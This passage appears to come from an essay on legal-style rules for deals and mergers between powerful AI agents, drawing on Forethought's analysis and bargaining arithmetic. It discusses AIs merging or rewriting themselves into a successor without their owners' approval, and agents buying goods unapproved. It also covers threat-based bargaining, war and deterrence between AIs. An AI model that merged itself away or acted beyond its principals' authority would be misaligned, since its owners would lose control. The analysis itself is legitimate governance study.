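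The rule should also make such conditions the default. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* reports that AI agents omitted clauses for future contingencies unless prompted to include them, even when the clauses could have improved the contract.

### People who never joined

Unconscionability protects the parties to a contract. A merger between A and B would also affect their owners, their users and other AIs, and if two governments had built them, it would affect everyone in both countries.

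The AIs may have had no authority to merge. Anthropic's agents bought and sold without asking their owners to approve each deal, and one employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. He can resell the snowboard, but an owner whose AI has rewritten itself into a joint successor may not be able to get the original AI back. Company directors generally need shareholders' approval before they merge the company out of existence, and a rule for AIs could require at least the same approval from the people they act for.

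Outsiders can lose even when the merger is fair to A and B. A third AI that used to sell to both would face a single buyer, which would also be harder to resist in a fight. Competition authorities review company mergers because deals that suit both companies can harm their customers. A similar standard for A and B would require that no outsider end up worse off than if the two had stayed separate and at peace.

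Giving every outsider a veto would replace one kind of extortion with another. Forethought notes that in a collective deal any one person can threaten to hold out for better terms, much as the shareholder with 6.2% did in *Dold v Murphy*. Setting something aside for outsiders would be simpler. Forethought thinks a tiny share of cosmic resources would almost completely satisfy many moral views, and recommends giving those views a small fraction of all resources. If merging creates 10 new units, A and B could give up one and both still gain.

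Someone must still claim a set-aside on behalf of those who can't. Forethought points out that much moral progress came from mistreated people campaigning for themselves, which chickens cannot do. Future designers could also create digital minds that never complain about their servitude. A rule that depends on complaints would miss both. Forethought also suggests limiting how the winners may use their resources, which might protect both groups better. For example, A and B could agree that the successor will not build weapons or do what outsiders regard as serious harm, regardless of which goal that would serve.

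### Whether the stronger side would agree

Once A knows it is the stronger side, it has little reason to accept a 70–30 baseline, because it would rather fight or keep the option of bluffing. The two AIs are more likely to agree while neither knows which of them will be A.

Suppose the stronger side gets 90 units and the weaker 10 without a rule, and 70 and 30 with one. If each AI has an even chance of being the stronger and both goals are linear, both arrangements are worth 50 units on average, so the rule benefits them only through what it saves on weapons and wars. If it saves each of them 4 units, an AI will accept it as long as it thinks its chance of being the stronger is at most 60%.

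The result changes if the AIs value resources logarithmically. At even odds, each would value the gamble without the rule the same as a guaranteed 30 units, and the gamble with the rule the same as about 46. Each would accept the rule until it was about 81% sure of being the stronger. The case for early agreement therefore depends heavily on risk aversion. Governments are probably risk-averse about losing everything, but a paperclip maximiser that values the last paperclip as much as the first is not.

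Forethought compares early deals to choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. It thinks deals made under such uncertainty tend to benefit everyone, while later deals depend more on threats and outside options. But it grants that the veil is only partial. The United States and China already know something about who is ahead, and so would two AIs that had watched each other grow.

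An early agreement also has to hold once the two sides learn which of them is stronger. If A learns that it is, it can gain 20 units by abandoning the rule if B gives in to its demands. If B can be relied on to refuse, A gains at most the 2 units by which war beats peace. Forethought suggests that each side could hand some of its systems to an AI that would damage that side if it broke the deal. To deter A, the damage would have to exceed 20 units if B would give in, or 2 if B would refuse. B would also have to verify that A had not secretly disabled the AI, which Forethought admits could be difficult.

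If one side is already ahead, the two can still reach an agreement, but on worse terms for the weaker side. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer the stronger a larger share of the gains to settle now, and that both can do better this way than by waiting. For A and B, the result would be something like the 73–27 limit, under which B keeps 17 of the 20 units that A was demanding and gives up 3.
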